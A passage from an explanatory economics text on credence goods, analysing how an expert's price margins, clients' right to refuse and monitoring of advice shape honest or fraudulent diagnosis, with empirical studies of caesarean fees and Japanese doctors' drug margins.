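| 50 and 90 | false alarms in 25% of minor cases | always buys | 30 | 4 | 8 |
| 50 and 90 | false alarms in 37.5% of minor cases | always buys | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| 50 and 120 | false alarms in about 11% of minor cases | buys half the time | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| 50 and 150 | always the truth | buys a third of the time | 30 | 0 | 12 |

In every equilibrium in the table, the expert earns 30 and the client receives the rest of the surplus. She therefore gets the most when nothing is wasted, which requires the expert to tell the truth and the client to follow his advice every time. Both happen only in the fully-disclosing equilibrium at prices of 50 and 90. Neither honest advice nor equal margins alone guarantee her a gain, because she gains nothing when he tells the truth at prices of 50 and 150, and he may still raise false alarms when margins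 are equal.

The model therefore puts an upper limit of 12 on her gain but does not predict that she will get it. Assuming that the players settle on an expert-optimal equilibrium does not narrow the prediction, because all of these equilibria are equally good for him. If he felt slightly guilty about giving the wrong treatment, he would stop raising false alarms at 50 and 90, where they earn him nothing, but he could still post 50 and 150, where he is already honest. A better reason to doubt that he would post 150 is that clients would have to refuse the serious treatment exactly two times in three, and no client has any reason to choose that frequency over another.

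### When serious problems are common

If q is above 0.4, the expert does best by giving no useful advice. Suppose 60 clients in 100 have a serious problem. A client who knows only this expects to lose 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 150 = 110 without treatment. The expert charges 110 for the serious treatment, prices the minor one above 50 so that nobody wants it, and sells the serious treatment to everyone. He earns 50 per client, compared with 30 from honest advice at prices of 50 and 90.

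Partly informative advice would not help the expert either. If it raised some clients' belief above 0.6, it would have to leave others below 0.6, and he would earn less than 50 from each of those. Since he must earn the same from every message, his total profit would fall. Hu and Lei show that the silent equilibrium is the only one when q is above the threshold.

The client gains nothing, because the price equals her expected loss. Of every 100 clients, 40 have a minor problem and receive a treatment that costs 40 more than the one they needed. This wastes an average of 16 per client. The expert deceives no one, since every client knows that he sells the serious treatment regardless of the diagnosis. A garage would be doing the same if it replaced the cooler in every overheating car without claiming to have checked the gasket first.

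The next table shows how the outcome changes with q.

| Probability of a serious problem (q) | Expert's profit | Most the client can gain | Least possible waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.39 | 30 | 23.4 | 0 |
| 0.41 | 31 | 0 | 23.6 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 0 | 8 |

Below the threshold, the most the client can gain rises with q, because only a client with a serious problem pays less than the treatment is worth to her. This maximum reaches almost 24 when q is just below 0.4 and drops to zero when q is just above it. The expert's profit hardly changes at the threshold, so whether clients get honest advice depends on a difference of 1 in his profit.

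Above the threshold, the right to refuse reduces the total surplus. A committed client with q = 0.6 would get the right treatment, and the expert would keep the full surplus of 66. When she can refuse, he earns 50, she still gains nothing, and the remaining 16 is lost.

Hu and Lei extend the threshold to any number of problems, each with its own treatment. They rank the problems by the surplus from curing them, and find that the expert gains by giving advice exactly when staying silent would earn him less than the second-highest surplus. To profit from advice, he must sell at least two different treatments, and each must earn him more than silence would. No treatment can earn more than the surplus from curing the problem it is meant for, so at least one of the two earns no more than the second-highest surplus. With two problems, the threshold is the lower surplus, which is 30 in the running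 example. If two problems tie for the highest surplus, advice helps him whatever clients initially believe, as long as every problem is possible.

### When both problems do the same harm

When the two losses are equal, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume, curing the minor problem creates the larger surplus. If both losses are v = 100 and the costs stay at 20 and 60, curing a minor problem creates a surplus of 80 and curing a serious one creates 40.

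A client will now pay 100 for the serious treatment whatever she believes, since it removes a loss of 100 either way. The expert can therefore always earn 40 from it. She will pay 100(1 − r) for the minor treatment, which earns him 80 − 100r. The higher of the two profits falls from 80 to 40 as her belief r rises from 0 to 0.4, then stays at 40. This curve has no dip, so the envelope coincides with it and the expert never gains by giving advice.

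When q is below (c2 − c1)/v, again 0.4, the only equilibrium is silent, and everyone gets the minor treatment. At q = 0.2, the expert charges 80 for it and earns 60. The client pays 80 and bears an expected loss of 20 from an uncured serious problem, so she is no better off than with no treatment. Correct treatment would have created 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72, so undertreatment wastes 12.

When q is above 0.4, the expert earns 40 whether he is silent or honest. In the honest equilibrium, he charges 60 for the minor treatment and 100 for the serious one, a margin of 40 on each. Treatment spares the client a loss of 100, so she gains 40 if he tells her the problem is minor and nothing if he tells her it is serious. Her expected gain is therefore (1 − q)(c2 − c1), or 16 at q = 0.6. In the silent equilibrium, he sells every client the serious treatment for 100, and she gains nothing.

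This reverses the running example, in which clients with a serious problem benefited because the others refused to pay more, and honest advice required serious problems to be rare. Now clients with a minor problem benefit, and honest advice requires serious problems to be common. In both cases, the problem with the smaller surplus sets the margin, and honesty is profitable only if that problem is common enough.

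### Does honesty survive without commitment?

Dulleck and Kerschbamer reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their Lemma 8 states that when clients are alike and can verify the treatment, the honest equal-margin equilibria of their first lemma remain the only ones even if clients can refuse. They omit the proof, saying it is similar to that of the first lemma. They add in a footnote that a client with only one expert available will not leave him, because his price does not exceed v.

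The prices in the article's first lemma contradict the footnote's claim. With committed clients and no cost of visiting, a single expert facing equal losses of 100 and q = 0.2 charges equal margins of 72, at prices of 92 and 132. A client who hears that her problem is serious would have to pay 132 to avoid a loss of 100, so she refuses, just as the client with a minor problem refused to pay 62 in the running example. The claim holds for a different case in the same article, in which the expert is liable but clients cannot verify the treatment. In that case, a single expert charges one price for both treatments, and it never exceeds v.

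A cost of visiting the expert can rescue the lemma, because he must lower his prices to make the trip worthwhile. If each visit costs the client d, the price of the serious treatment in the first lemma is

v − d + (1 − q)(c2 − c1).

This exceeds v whenever d is less than (1 − q)(c2 − c1), which is 32 in the example. At d = 32, the formula gives prices of 60 and 100, which a client would accept after either diagnosis. Lemma 8 can therefore apply to a single expert only if a visit is quite expensive.

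Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an expert who earns the same on both treatments is honest. Under this assumption, when a visit costs less than 32, a single expert can post prices of 60 and 100 and earn 40. He can instead sell everyone the minor treatment for 80 − d and earn 60 − d. If a visit costs less than 20, he earns more this way and undertreats everyone with a serious problem. If it costs between 20 and 32, he is honest, but the client keeps part of the surplus. At d = 25, for example, he earns 40 from honest treatment and would earn only 35 from undertreatment, and the client is 7 better off than if she had stayed at home. So the lemma fails for a single expert even under this assumption, unless visits cost enough. The objection does not apply to competing experts who charge 20 and 60, since a client would accept either price after any diagnosis.

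The examples above fit the finding by Fong and colleagues that fraudulent equilibria always exist when clients can refuse. In the running example, the expert may raise false alarms when q is below 0.4, and he overtreats every client with a minor problem when q is above 0.4. With equal losses, he undertreats when q is below 0.4 and may overtreat when it is above 0.4.

The client in their model can only accept or refuse the treatment the expert recommends, whereas Hu and Lei's client can buy any treatment on the list. Hu and Lei show that the expert earns the same profit in both cases, because he can steer a client who chooses from the list by setting a very high price on any treatment he does not want to sell. The client's right to refuse therefore limits his profit, and letting her choose a different treatment does not reduce it further.

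Fong and colleagues also compared a market in which clients can verify the treatment with one in which they cannot, but liability requires the expert to cure the problem. For some combinations of costs and probabilities, the market with liability wastes less, which they contrast with the usual view that markets with verifiable treatments are efficient and markets with liability are not. They also found that the presence of some honest experts can make the dishonest ones cheat more.

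### When the loss can take any value

Assuming only two possible problems is a simplification, since a car's warning light may indicate anything from a loose fuel cap to a broken catalytic converter. In *Equilibrium Information in Credence Goods*, Liu and Ma (2022) let the client's loss take any value in a range and find that every equilibrium is inefficient, because some problems worth repairing remain unrepaired. Liu and Ma (2024) state the same result in their article of that title in *Games and Economic Behavior*.

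Their model also differs from Hu and Lei's in other ways. The expert diagnoses the client, learns her loss exactly, and only then quotes a price or turns her away. If she accepts, he must cure the problem, but she cannot verify what the repair cost him. Because he posts no price list, the result does not show that equal-margin price lists fail when there are many problems.

In one of their examples, the loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3, and a problem with loss L costs L²/2 to repair. A repair is worth its cost if the loss is below 2, but the expert can't repair all these problems for certain. If he did, clients would accept any price he quoted for a repair, so he would always quote his highest price. He would therefore have to charge a single price, and clients would pay no more than 1.5, the average loss between 1 and 2. But a problem with a loss just under 2 costs almost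 2 to repair, so he would turn that client away.

The example has two simple equilibria. In the first, the expert charges everyone he treats the same price, about 1.31, and turns away anyone whose loss is above about 1.62. Clients with small losses pay more than their loss, those with larger losses pay less, and clients gain nothing on average. In the second, he quotes each client a price equal to her loss, so the price reveals her problem. To stop him from exaggerating, clients must refuse more often as the price rises. They always accept a price of 1, accept 1.5 a third of the time, and never accept 2.

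The expert is honest in the second equilibrium, but it wastes more of the possible surplus. The expert earns about 0.083 per client, compared with about 0.135 in the first equilibrium and a best possible surplus of about 0.167. Clients gain nothing in either, so honesty lowers the total surplus in this example without helping them. In other examples, with different repair costs, the honest equilibrium does better. Liu and Ma consider the single-price equilibrium more plausible, because the honest one requires clients to refuse each price with a precisely calculated probability. Both equilibria still exist with several experts, since a client who expects the same quote everywhere has no reason to look further.

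With a less precise diagnosis, every worthwhile repair would take place, but the client would still gain nothing. Suppose the expert uses a test that shows only whether the loss is below 2, and the client can see which test he uses. He then charges 1.5 to everyone whose problem is worth repairing. These repairs cost him about 1.17 on average, so he accepts all of these clients and earns the full surplus of 0.167.

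With posted prices and verifiable repairs, the expert could charge equal margins, but he could not make a profit this way and still serve every client worth treating. A client whose loss is just under 2 will pay barely more than the cost of her repair, so he could keep her only with a margin close to zero. With any larger margin, he would lose the clients whose repairs create the least surplus.

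## Why monitoring the advice can leave the client no better off

A client who is free to refuse may gain 12 from honest advice, but she may also gain nothing, because an expert with equal margins loses nothing by raising false alarms. In *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, Hu and Lei add monitoring of the expert's advice to the model and find that it does not help her. Weak monitoring does not change the range of her possible gains. Strong monitoring makes the advice more believable, and the expert raises his price until she gains nothing.

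### A test that sometimes reaches the client unaltered

In this version of the game, the expert also announces a diagnostic test to the client when he posts his prices. The test is a rule that sets how likely each result is for each problem. A fully revealing test always reports the true problem, while a cruder one might report "serious" for every serious problem and for one in ten minor problems.

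The second change comes after the diagnosis, when the expert knows both the problem and the test result. With probability χ, called his *credibility*, the client receives the result unaltered. Otherwise he can tell her whatever he likes. He learns whether he is free to lie only after he has announced the test, and the client never learns this. She then chooses from the price list as before.

Credibility can stand for the chance that an outside body is checking the consultation. Hu and Lei suggest a second reading, in which a clinic depends on drug companies and may distort its results to please them. The idea comes from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022), whose main example is a central bank that reports on the economy under pressure from a head of state.

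When credibility is zero, the announced test does not constrain the expert's advice. The advice is then cheap talk, so the results for a client who is free to refuse apply unchanged.

### What a fully credible expert does

With a credibility of one, the expert can never alter the result. Economists call this case *Bayesian persuasion*, after *Bayesian Persuasion*, in which Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how someone can sway a rational listener merely by choosing what she will learn. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone if she learned nothing and convict 30 if she learned the truth. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result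 then makes guilt as likely as innocence, so the judge convicts 60. The prosecutor never lies to her, since she knows how he designed the investigation and the law obliges him to report its result.

The prosecutor keeps the evidence vague because stronger evidence would earn him nothing extra. A conviction is worth the same to him whether the judge is barely convinced or certain. The expert can charge more to a client who is more convinced, so he chooses a fully revealing test and prices of

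p1 = l1 = 50 and p2 = l2 = 150.

The expert tells every client the truth, and each client buys the treatment that fits her problem. She gains nothing, because she pays exactly what the problem would have cost her untreated. The expert earns 30 on a minor problem and 90 on a serious one, or 42 on average.

Without a monitor, clients would have to refuse the serious treatment two-thirds of the time at these prices. A monitor who guarantees honest advice lets the expert sell that treatment to everyone who needs it.

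Truthful advice alone therefore doesn't make the client better off. She gains from equal margins because they hold the price of the serious treatment down to 90, and the expert accepts that limit only because clients would not otherwise believe him. Once a monitor confirms that his advice is honest, he can drop equal margins and charge what the treatment is worth to her.

### How much monitoring it takes

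Between these extremes, the expert has to decide whether his credibility is high enough to justify a price above 90. Suppose he announces a fully revealing test and charges 50 for the minor treatment and something over 90 for the serious one. The serious treatment now has the larger margin, so whenever he is free to lie he says "serious". The client therefore hears false alarms in a share 1 − χ of minor cases. With x = 1 − χ in the earlier formula for false alarms, the probability of a serious problem after she hears "serious" is

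q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − χ)).

If the expert's credibility is 0.5, the probability that the client's problem is serious when he recommends the serious treatment is one third. She expects to lose 83.3 without treatment, so she will not pay even 90, and the plan fails. If his credibility is 0.7, the probability is about 0.45 and she will pay up to 95.5. He then earns 35.5 each time he sells the serious treatment, more than the 30 he earns under equal margins.

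The plan becomes profitable once she will pay more than 90, which requires a probability above 0.4. Solving for χ gives Hu and Lei's threshold:

[(c2 − c1) − q(l2 − l1)] / [(1 − q)(c2 − c1)] = (40 − 20) / (0.8 × 40) = 0.625.

If monitoring covers at most 62.5% of consultations, it changes neither the expert's profit of 30 nor the client's range of possible gains, from 0 to 12. The honest equilibrium at prices of 50 and 90 still exists, and it is the only one that gives her the full 12. Her worst outcome at those prices, in which the expert raises a false alarm in 37.5% of minor cases, also remains possible because at least 37.5% of consultations go unchecked.

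The threshold falls as serious problems become more common. It is 0.83 when q = 0.1, 0.36 when q = 0.3 and 0.04 when q = 0.39. When q = 0.39, honest advice at equal margins would have given the client as much as 23.4, and checking one consultation in twenty is enough to leave her with none of that.

Above q = 0.4, the client gains nothing from the expert, whether or not he is monitored. Any credibility lets him earn more. At q = 0.6, his profit rises steadily from 50 with no monitoring to 66 with full credibility, because monitoring prevents overtreatment and he keeps the whole saving.

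### The outcome at a credibility of 0.8

Suppose a monitor checks four consultations in five. After hearing "serious", the client puts the probability of a serious problem at 0.2/0.36, or about 0.56. She expects to lose 105.6 without treatment, and the expert charges that amount. The table covers 100 clients.

| Client's problem | Number of clients | What she hears | What she pays | Her gain over no treatment | Expert's margin |
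|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 20 | "serious" | 105.6 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Minor, consultation checked | 64 | "minor" | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Minor, consultation unchecked | 16 | "serious" | 105.6 | −55.6 | 45.6 |

The gains of the 20 clients with a serious problem cancel the losses of the 16 who receive a false alarm, so on average a client is no better off than if she had bought nothing. The expert earns 35.6 per client. The 16 unnecessary treatments waste 40 each, which averages 6.4 across all clients and accounts for the rest of the 42.

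An expert who lies whenever he can will still announce a perfectly honest test, because he bears the cost of every false alarm himself. His clients gain nothing in any case, so his profit is whatever surplus remains after waste. He could announce a test that raises a false alarm in one minor case in sixteen and charge 100 for the serious treatment, but he would then earn only 34. Beforehand, he would also prefer not to override the result when nobody is checking. Once the client is in front of him, however, calling a minor problem serious earns him an extra 15.6, and she knows he will do it.

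A credibility of 0.8 can support a price of at most 105.6. At a price of 110, the expert would need a credibility of at least 0.83 to sell the serious treatment every time, and with any less his profit would fall to 30. His profit would also fall to 30 if he had already posted 105.6 and his credibility then slipped to 0.79. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a *collapse of trust* and show that it can occur in any setting of the kind they study where the sender benefits from being able to commit. Hu and Lei's expert avoids it by cutting his price whenever he is less credible, so his profit declines smoothly to 30 as his credibility falls to 0.625.

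A less credible adviser can help the listener in both models, but for different reasons. In the central bank example, a firm decides how much to invest. If the bank is fully credible, its leader commissions a vague report that leaves the firm with an expected profit of 1/4, the same as without the report. If the bank's credibility is only 2/3, the leader must commission a fully revealing report to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. In a credence-good market with prices held fixed, a less credible expert also announces a more revealing test, as long as his credibility is still what persuades the client to buy the serious treatment. But he overrides that test more often, and the two effects on the client cancel exactly. The client can gain from the expert's lower credibility only because it forces him to charge less.

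### What happens to the total surplus

The next table shows how the surplus changes with credibility. Its first row assumes that the players are in the client's best equilibrium.

| Credibility | Price of the serious treatment | Expert's profit | Client value | Waste | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.625 | 90 | 30 | 12 | 0 | 42 |
| 0.65 | 91.7 | 30.8 | 0 | 11.2 | 30.8 |
| 0.7 | 95.5 | 32.4 | 0 | 9.6 | 32.4 |
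| 0.8 | 105.6 | 35.6 | 0 | 6.4 | 35.6 |
| 0.9 | 121.4 | 38.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 38.8 |
| 1 | 150 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 42 |

Just past the threshold, the surplus drops from 42 to 30. The expert's profit barely rises above 30, but to earn that little extra he must charge slightly more than 90 with unequal margins, and he then raises a false alarm in every unchecked minor case. These false alarms occur in 37.5% of all minor cases and waste 12, exactly what the client used to gain. From there, each additional percentage point of credibility saves 0.32, so the surplus returns to 42 only when the monitor catches everything.

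The drop is not certain. If the expert was already raising as many false alarms as clients would tolerate, the surplus was 30 before monitoring began and the client loses nothing. Monitoring cannot raise the most the client can gain, and whether it harms her depends on how honest the expert was without it.

The expert, by contrast, would pay up to 12 per client for perfect credibility, since it would raise his profit from 30 to 42. A seller who volunteers for audits may therefore be doing so to charge more. Fines need not change this, because an expert facing a fine large enough to deter every lie would be fully credible and could charge 50 and 150.

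Hu and Lei conclude that their findings do not support monitoring as a way to protect clients while experts set their own prices, but they do not call it wasteful. At q = 0.6 monitoring always raises the total surplus, and at q = 0.2 it does so above 0.625 too if the alternative is an equilibrium full of false alarms. However, the model omits the monitor's cost, and at q = 0.2 raising credibility from 0.8 to 0.9 saves only 3.2 per client.

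### When the expert knows less or the client knows more

In the main model, the expert sees the client's problem directly. Hu and Lei also consider an expert who sees only the test result, like a doctor who depends on a laboratory. His prices, his profit and the range of the client's gains stay the same. He can learn the problem by choosing a fully revealing test, which he is willing to do at any level of credibility when q = 0.2. He also doesn't need to know the problem to lie, because above the threshold he says "serious" to everyone whenever he can.

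It matters more whether the client knows if her own consultation was checked. Suppose she does, for example because checked advice carries an official stamp. With a credibility of 0.8, the expert charges 50 and 150. He earns 42 per client when the advice carries the stamp, because clients believe it completely. Without the stamp, he is back to cheap talk at prices of 50 and 150 and earns 30, while clients refuse many of his recommendations. His average profit is

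0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 30 = 39.6.

The client again gains nothing, and the remaining 2.4 is lost. Secret checks earn the expert 35.6 at the same credibility. He prefers this arrangement to secret checks when q is below 0.4, and prefers secret checks when q is above 0.4.

The stamp is worse for the client than secret checks when credibility is low. Even if a monitor checks only one consultation in ten, the expert can earn 0.1 × 42 + 0.9 × 30 = 31.2 by charging 50 and 150, compared with 30 from equal margins. He therefore abandons equal margins at any positive credibility, and the honest equilibrium that could have given the client 12 disappears. With secret checks, that equilibrium would have survived up to a credibility of 0.625.

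A regulator might instead publish how often each expert recommends the serious treatment, without checking individual consultations. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies a sender who can change a test secretly as long as the overall share of each message stays the same. That restriction is enough to make the expert in this model fully credible. If everyone can see that he tells 20 clients in 100 that their problem is serious, he cannot raise the number. He could warn the wrong 20, but he would earn no more. An expert who is honest when he has nothing to gain from lying would therefore tell the truth, charge 50 and 150, and keep the whole 42, so the client would get reliable advice but gain nothing from it.

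*Credible Persuasion* considers a related case, an empirical study that assumes physicians commit to a recommendation policy. The paper finds that patients in that setting need to know only the distribution of recommendations for the assumption to hold.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The client loses her gain because the expert raises his prices, so the result requires an expert who can set them freely. When an outside body imposes the price list, monitoring does not change the most she can gain, as Hu and Lei also show.

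The result also depends on there being only one expert. At a credibility of 0.8, the client gains nothing from an expert who charges 50 and 105.6. A rival could charge 50 and 90, tell the truth and leave her with a gain of 12. Hu and Lei do not model competition, but experts should undercut each other here as they do in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's market. The client would then receive the full gain of 42, and monitoring would not benefit her further, provided that experts with equal margins are honest.

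Competition helps the client in this argument because rivals cut their prices, but having more advisers does not guarantee her better information. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) notes that competition increases disclosure in some earlier models and reduces it in others.

The last assumption is that the players settle on an equilibrium that is best for the expert. At full credibility, this assumption matters little. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) prove that the sender's payoff is unique even if the listener does not break ties in the sender's favour, provided that each choice that is ever optimal for her is her only optimal choice at some belief. This condition fails at prices of 50 and 150, because a client is always indifferent between treatment and no treatment when she knows her problem. It holds if the expert charges 49 and 149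 instead, which costs him at most 1.

At intermediate credibility, the assumption matters more. Suppose the prices are 50 and 105.6, credibility is 0.8, and the expert reverses every result he is free to alter, calling minor problems serious and serious ones minor. A client who hears "serious" then puts the probability of a serious problem at one half. She expects to lose 100 without treatment, so she refuses to pay 105.6. A client who hears "minor" has a 6% chance of a serious problem, which the minor treatment would not cure. That treatment is therefore worth only 47 to her, and she refuses to pay 50. Since no client buys treatment, the expert earns nothing whatever he says and has no reason to stop lying. This is an equilibrium for that price list and test, although even a slight dislike of lying would end it.

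Sellers and clients may not calculate this precisely. The client gains nothing only because the expert charges the highest price that his credibility allows. If he charged 100 instead of 105.6 to be safe and kept the fully revealing test, he would earn 33.6 and she would gain 2.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) provides some laboratory evidence on the effect of credibility. The experiment varied how far senders had to stick to the rule they had announced. Subjects responded in the directions the theory predicts, but not all by the predicted amounts. Some took too little account of commitment, and told receivers less than they should have when the receivers could not verify the information. The experiment tests a version of the model with two states and two actions, in which the sender sets no prices, so it does not show whether real experts would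 use greater credibility to charge higher prices.

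## What happens when prices are set from outside

An expert who sets his own prices can charge more for the serious treatment when monitoring improves. He can't if a government or an insurer fixes his prices, as many do for doctors and hospitals. Proposition 5 of Hu and Lei's credibility paper gives the most a client can gain under any imposed price list. She does well if the expert's margins on the two treatments are equal, but she can lose almost all of that gain if the regulator makes a small mistake, even one that lowers a price.

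### How a lower price can hurt the client

Suppose a regulator imposes prices of 40 and 80 in the running example, so that both margins are 20. If the expert is honest, a client with a minor problem pays 40 to avoid a loss of 50, and a client with a serious one pays 80 to avoid a loss of 150. Before the diagnosis, she expects to gain

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 70 = 22.

The expert earns 20, so together they receive the full surplus of 42.

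Now the regulator cuts the price of the minor treatment to 39 and leaves the serious treatment at 80. The expert earns 19 from the minor treatment and 20 from the serious one. If the client always bought the serious treatment when he recommended it, he would recommend it to everyone. He is willing to recommend the minor treatment only if she refuses the serious treatment one time in twenty, because recommending either then earns him 19 on average. She refuses some of the time only if the serious treatment is worth exactly its price to her, which happens when she puts the probability of a serious problem at 0.3. Of every 100 clients, 80 have a minor problem, and the expert must give about 47 of them false alarms to leave her with that belief.

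A client who hears "serious" now gains nothing on average. The 33 clients in 100 who hear "minor" gain 11 each, an average of about 3.7 across all clients. The price cut saves clients 1 on each minor treatment but leaves the average client more than 18 worse off.

If the regulator instead cuts the price of the serious treatment to 79, the minor treatment has the larger margin. The expert sells it to everyone and says nothing that might lead a client to buy the serious one. The client pays 40 and still expects to lose 30 from an uncured serious problem. The total is 70, the same as her expected loss without treatment, so she gains nothing.

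The table gives the client's greatest possible gain when nobody monitors the expert.

| Prices | Margins | Client's greatest gain | Expert's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 80 | 20 and 20 | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| 39 and 79 | 19 and 19 | 23 | 19 | 42 |
| 39 and 80 | 19 and 20 | 3.7 | 19 | 22.7 |
| 40 and 79 | 20 and 19 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 and 80 | 0 and 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 40 and 60 | 20 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

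Even a large cut in one price may not make up for the lost advice. If the price of the minor treatment falls from 40 to 20, the client buys it whatever the expert says and gains 20, less than she gained when it cost 40. If the regulator lowers both prices by the same amount, she keeps the whole reduction.

Hu and Lei's Corollary 3 states that her greatest gain drops in this way around every equal-margin list. The drop does not vanish as the price change gets smaller. Starting from 40 and 80, even a tiny cut in the price of the serious treatment costs her

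q × [l2 − (p2 − p1)] = 0.2 × (150 − 40) = 22,

because a client with a serious problem saves the price difference of 40 but bears the loss of 150.

Equal margins therefore maximise the total surplus, and the regulator can choose the size of the margin to divide that surplus between the client and the expert. With a common margin of m, the client gains 42 − m. The margin can be anything from 0 to 30. The expert would lose money below 0, and clients with a minor problem would refuse to pay above 30.

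### Monitoring when prices are fixed

The most the client can gain under a given price list is the same at every level of credibility. At prices of 39 and 80, a monitor who checks every consultation can stop the expert from altering a test result, but the expert still chooses the test. He announces one that gives a false alarm in 58% of minor cases, which again leaves the client at a belief of 0.3 after "serious". His profit rises from 19 to 19.7 because she no longer refuses, and her gain is still 3.7.

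But monitoring can rule out worse outcomes. Without it, the expert may give no useful advice at these prices, and the client then buys the minor treatment for 39 and gains only 1. If a monitor checks at least 42% of consultations, the expert does best in an equilibrium where the client gains 3.7.

The result also depends on the expert's freedom to design the test. If the regulator required a fully revealing test and a monitor checked every result, the client would gain 22.8 at prices of 39 and 80, and the unequal margins would do no harm.

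### Doctors' fees and caesarean births

This matters in practice only if experts respond to margins that someone else has set. Economists have studied this most closely in childbirth. *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births* (1999), a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains why. A caesarean takes about as much of a doctor's time and effort as a vaginal delivery but usually pays more, and the difference in pay varies between states under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes.

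In *Physician Fees and Procedure Intensity*, Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1998) used this variation for the years 1988 to 1992 and found that the caesarean rate rose by 3.9% for each additional $100 doctors received for the operation. Medicaid added less to the fee for a caesarean than private insurers did, and the researchers calculated that this explained between half and three-quarters of the gap in caesarean rates between Medicaid and privately insured patients.

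The size of this effect is in doubt. Grant (2009), in *Physician financial incentives and cesarean delivery*, repeated the analysis with the same data and found that much of the apparent effect came from coincidental trends. Gruber and colleagues had also accidentally left out some births. In Grant's corrected estimate, an extra $1,000 raises the caesarean rate by about one percentage point, a quarter of the original effect.

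*Does Physician Pay Affect Procedure Choice and Patient Health?* (Alexander, 2015) uses fee schedules from 36 states and Washington, D.C., for 1990 to 2008. At the start of 2000, the extra payment for a caesarean ranged from nothing in Michigan and Montana to $410.72 in Nebraska. Among all women likely to be on Medicaid, the estimated effect of the extra payment on the probability of a caesarean was positive but not statistically significant. In counties with many Medicaid patients, an extra $100 raised that probability by 0.6 percentage points, or about 4%.

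Alexander's comparison groups make it more likely that pay caused the difference. The Medicaid premium had no effect on women likely to have private insurance, whose doctors did not receive it. It also had no effect on women with a previous caesarean, for whom medical custom left doctors little choice. The effect disappeared in counties with a federal hospital, whose doctors earn a salary. This last comparison is rough, because only 43% of births in those counties took place in the federal hospital and the records do not show which ones.

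*Hospital and physician prices and treatment choice in labor and delivery* estimates that paying the doctor an extra $100 has an effect of 0.55 percentage points on treatment choice. Payments to the hospital had no significant effect overall, but they did affect treatment choice among groups of doctors who delivered at only one hospital.

These results concern relative pay. Health economists also study *supplier-induced demand*, in which a seller gets clients to buy more than they would if they knew what he knows. In the standard model, a doctor values income and leisure and dislikes giving unnecessary treatment. A lower fee for caesareans has two opposite effects. The doctor gains less from each operation, so he performs fewer (the substitution effect). He is also poorer, so he may perform more despite his dislike of unnecessary treatment (the income effect).

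Hu and Lei's expert shows only the substitution effect, because he has no scruples and his desire for money does not depend on how much he has. The NBER summary suggests that Medicaid fees produce mainly this effect, since Medicaid patients are a small part of most practices. Doctors who specialise in Medicare, the programme for older Americans, depend on it for much more of their income, and earlier studies found that they provided more care when its fees fell. An earlier study by Jonathan Gruber and Maria Owings also points to an income effect, as it found that American obstetricians performed more caesareans when the falling birth rate of the 1970s reduced their business.

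### Reforms that made the fees equal

Some payers have gone further and made the two fees equal. In 2005, the Italian region of Lombardy raised what hospitals received for a vaginal delivery to the caesarean rate, an increase of €70 for births without complications and €168 for births with them. *Fee Equalization and Appropriate Health Care* (Barili, Bertoli and Grembi, 2020) compares births there with births in neighbouring Veneto, where the caesarean fee remained 58% higher than the fee for a vaginal delivery. The data cover 716,445 weekday births from 2002 to 2008.

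Equal fees reduced the caesarean rate in Lombardy by 0.8 percentage points, or 2.5%. The fall was concentrated among low-risk women, and complications did not increase, but the effect disappeared after about a year. Barili and colleagues estimate that Lombardy paid €5,795 for each caesarean it avoided. They apply the average reduction to the whole period up to 2008, so the true cost may be higher if the effect lasted only a year.

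They also collect the results of similar reforms elsewhere.

| Reform | Change in fees | Change in caesareans |
|---|---|---|
| California Blue Cross, 1990s | caesarean −18%, vaginal +3% | −0.7%, not significant |
| Taiwan, 2005 | vaginal raised to the caesarean fee | none |
| Lombardy, 2005 | vaginal +4.2% without complications | −2.5%, gone in about a year |
| Minnesota Medicaid, 2009 | caesarean −33%, vaginal +12.2% | −3.2% |
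| England, 2013 | caesarean lowered, vaginal raised | a fall of less than 2% |

*Equalizing Physician Fees had Little Effect on Cesarean Rates* (1996) attributes even the small Californian change to the departure of doctors who had few patients in the plan, so the doctors who stayed may not have changed their decisions.

The reforms moved treatment in the direction the theory predicts, but only slightly. In the model with committed clients, the expert gives everyone the treatment with the larger margin, so a small price change can reverse his choice for every client. Real doctors appear to have other concerns, such as their patients' health, their reputation and the risk of a lawsuit. If the amount of money that would outweigh these concerns varies by doctor and patient, each extra $100 changes only a few decisions, and treatment responds gradually to price. Fees also explain little of the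 variation between hospitals. *Understanding Variation in Cesarean Section Use* (Kissel and Roy, 2025) finds that caesarean rates in the United States differ by a factor of up to ten across hospitals, with large differences even between similar patients.

### Doctors who sell the drugs they prescribe

In most of the childbirth studies, the researchers knew the fees but not what each delivery cost the doctor or hospital. The margin is easier to observe in the Japanese market for prescription drugs. Japanese doctors have traditionally sold the drugs they prescribe, and in 1995 they still dispensed 80% of them. The government sets the retail price, and the doctor buys at a lower wholesale price and keeps the difference, which came to about $43,000 per doctor in 1996.

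In *Experts' Agency Problems*, Iizuka (2001) estimated how strongly doctors' choices among more than 40 brands of drugs for high blood pressure depended on each drug's average margin, its price to the patient and its quality. Doctors favoured drugs with larger margins but also considered the patient. A doctor would impose an extra cost of 79 cents on a non-elderly patient to earn another dollar. The model implies that if the margin disappeared and retail prices stayed the same, demand for these drugs would fall by as much as 14% and spending by 21%.

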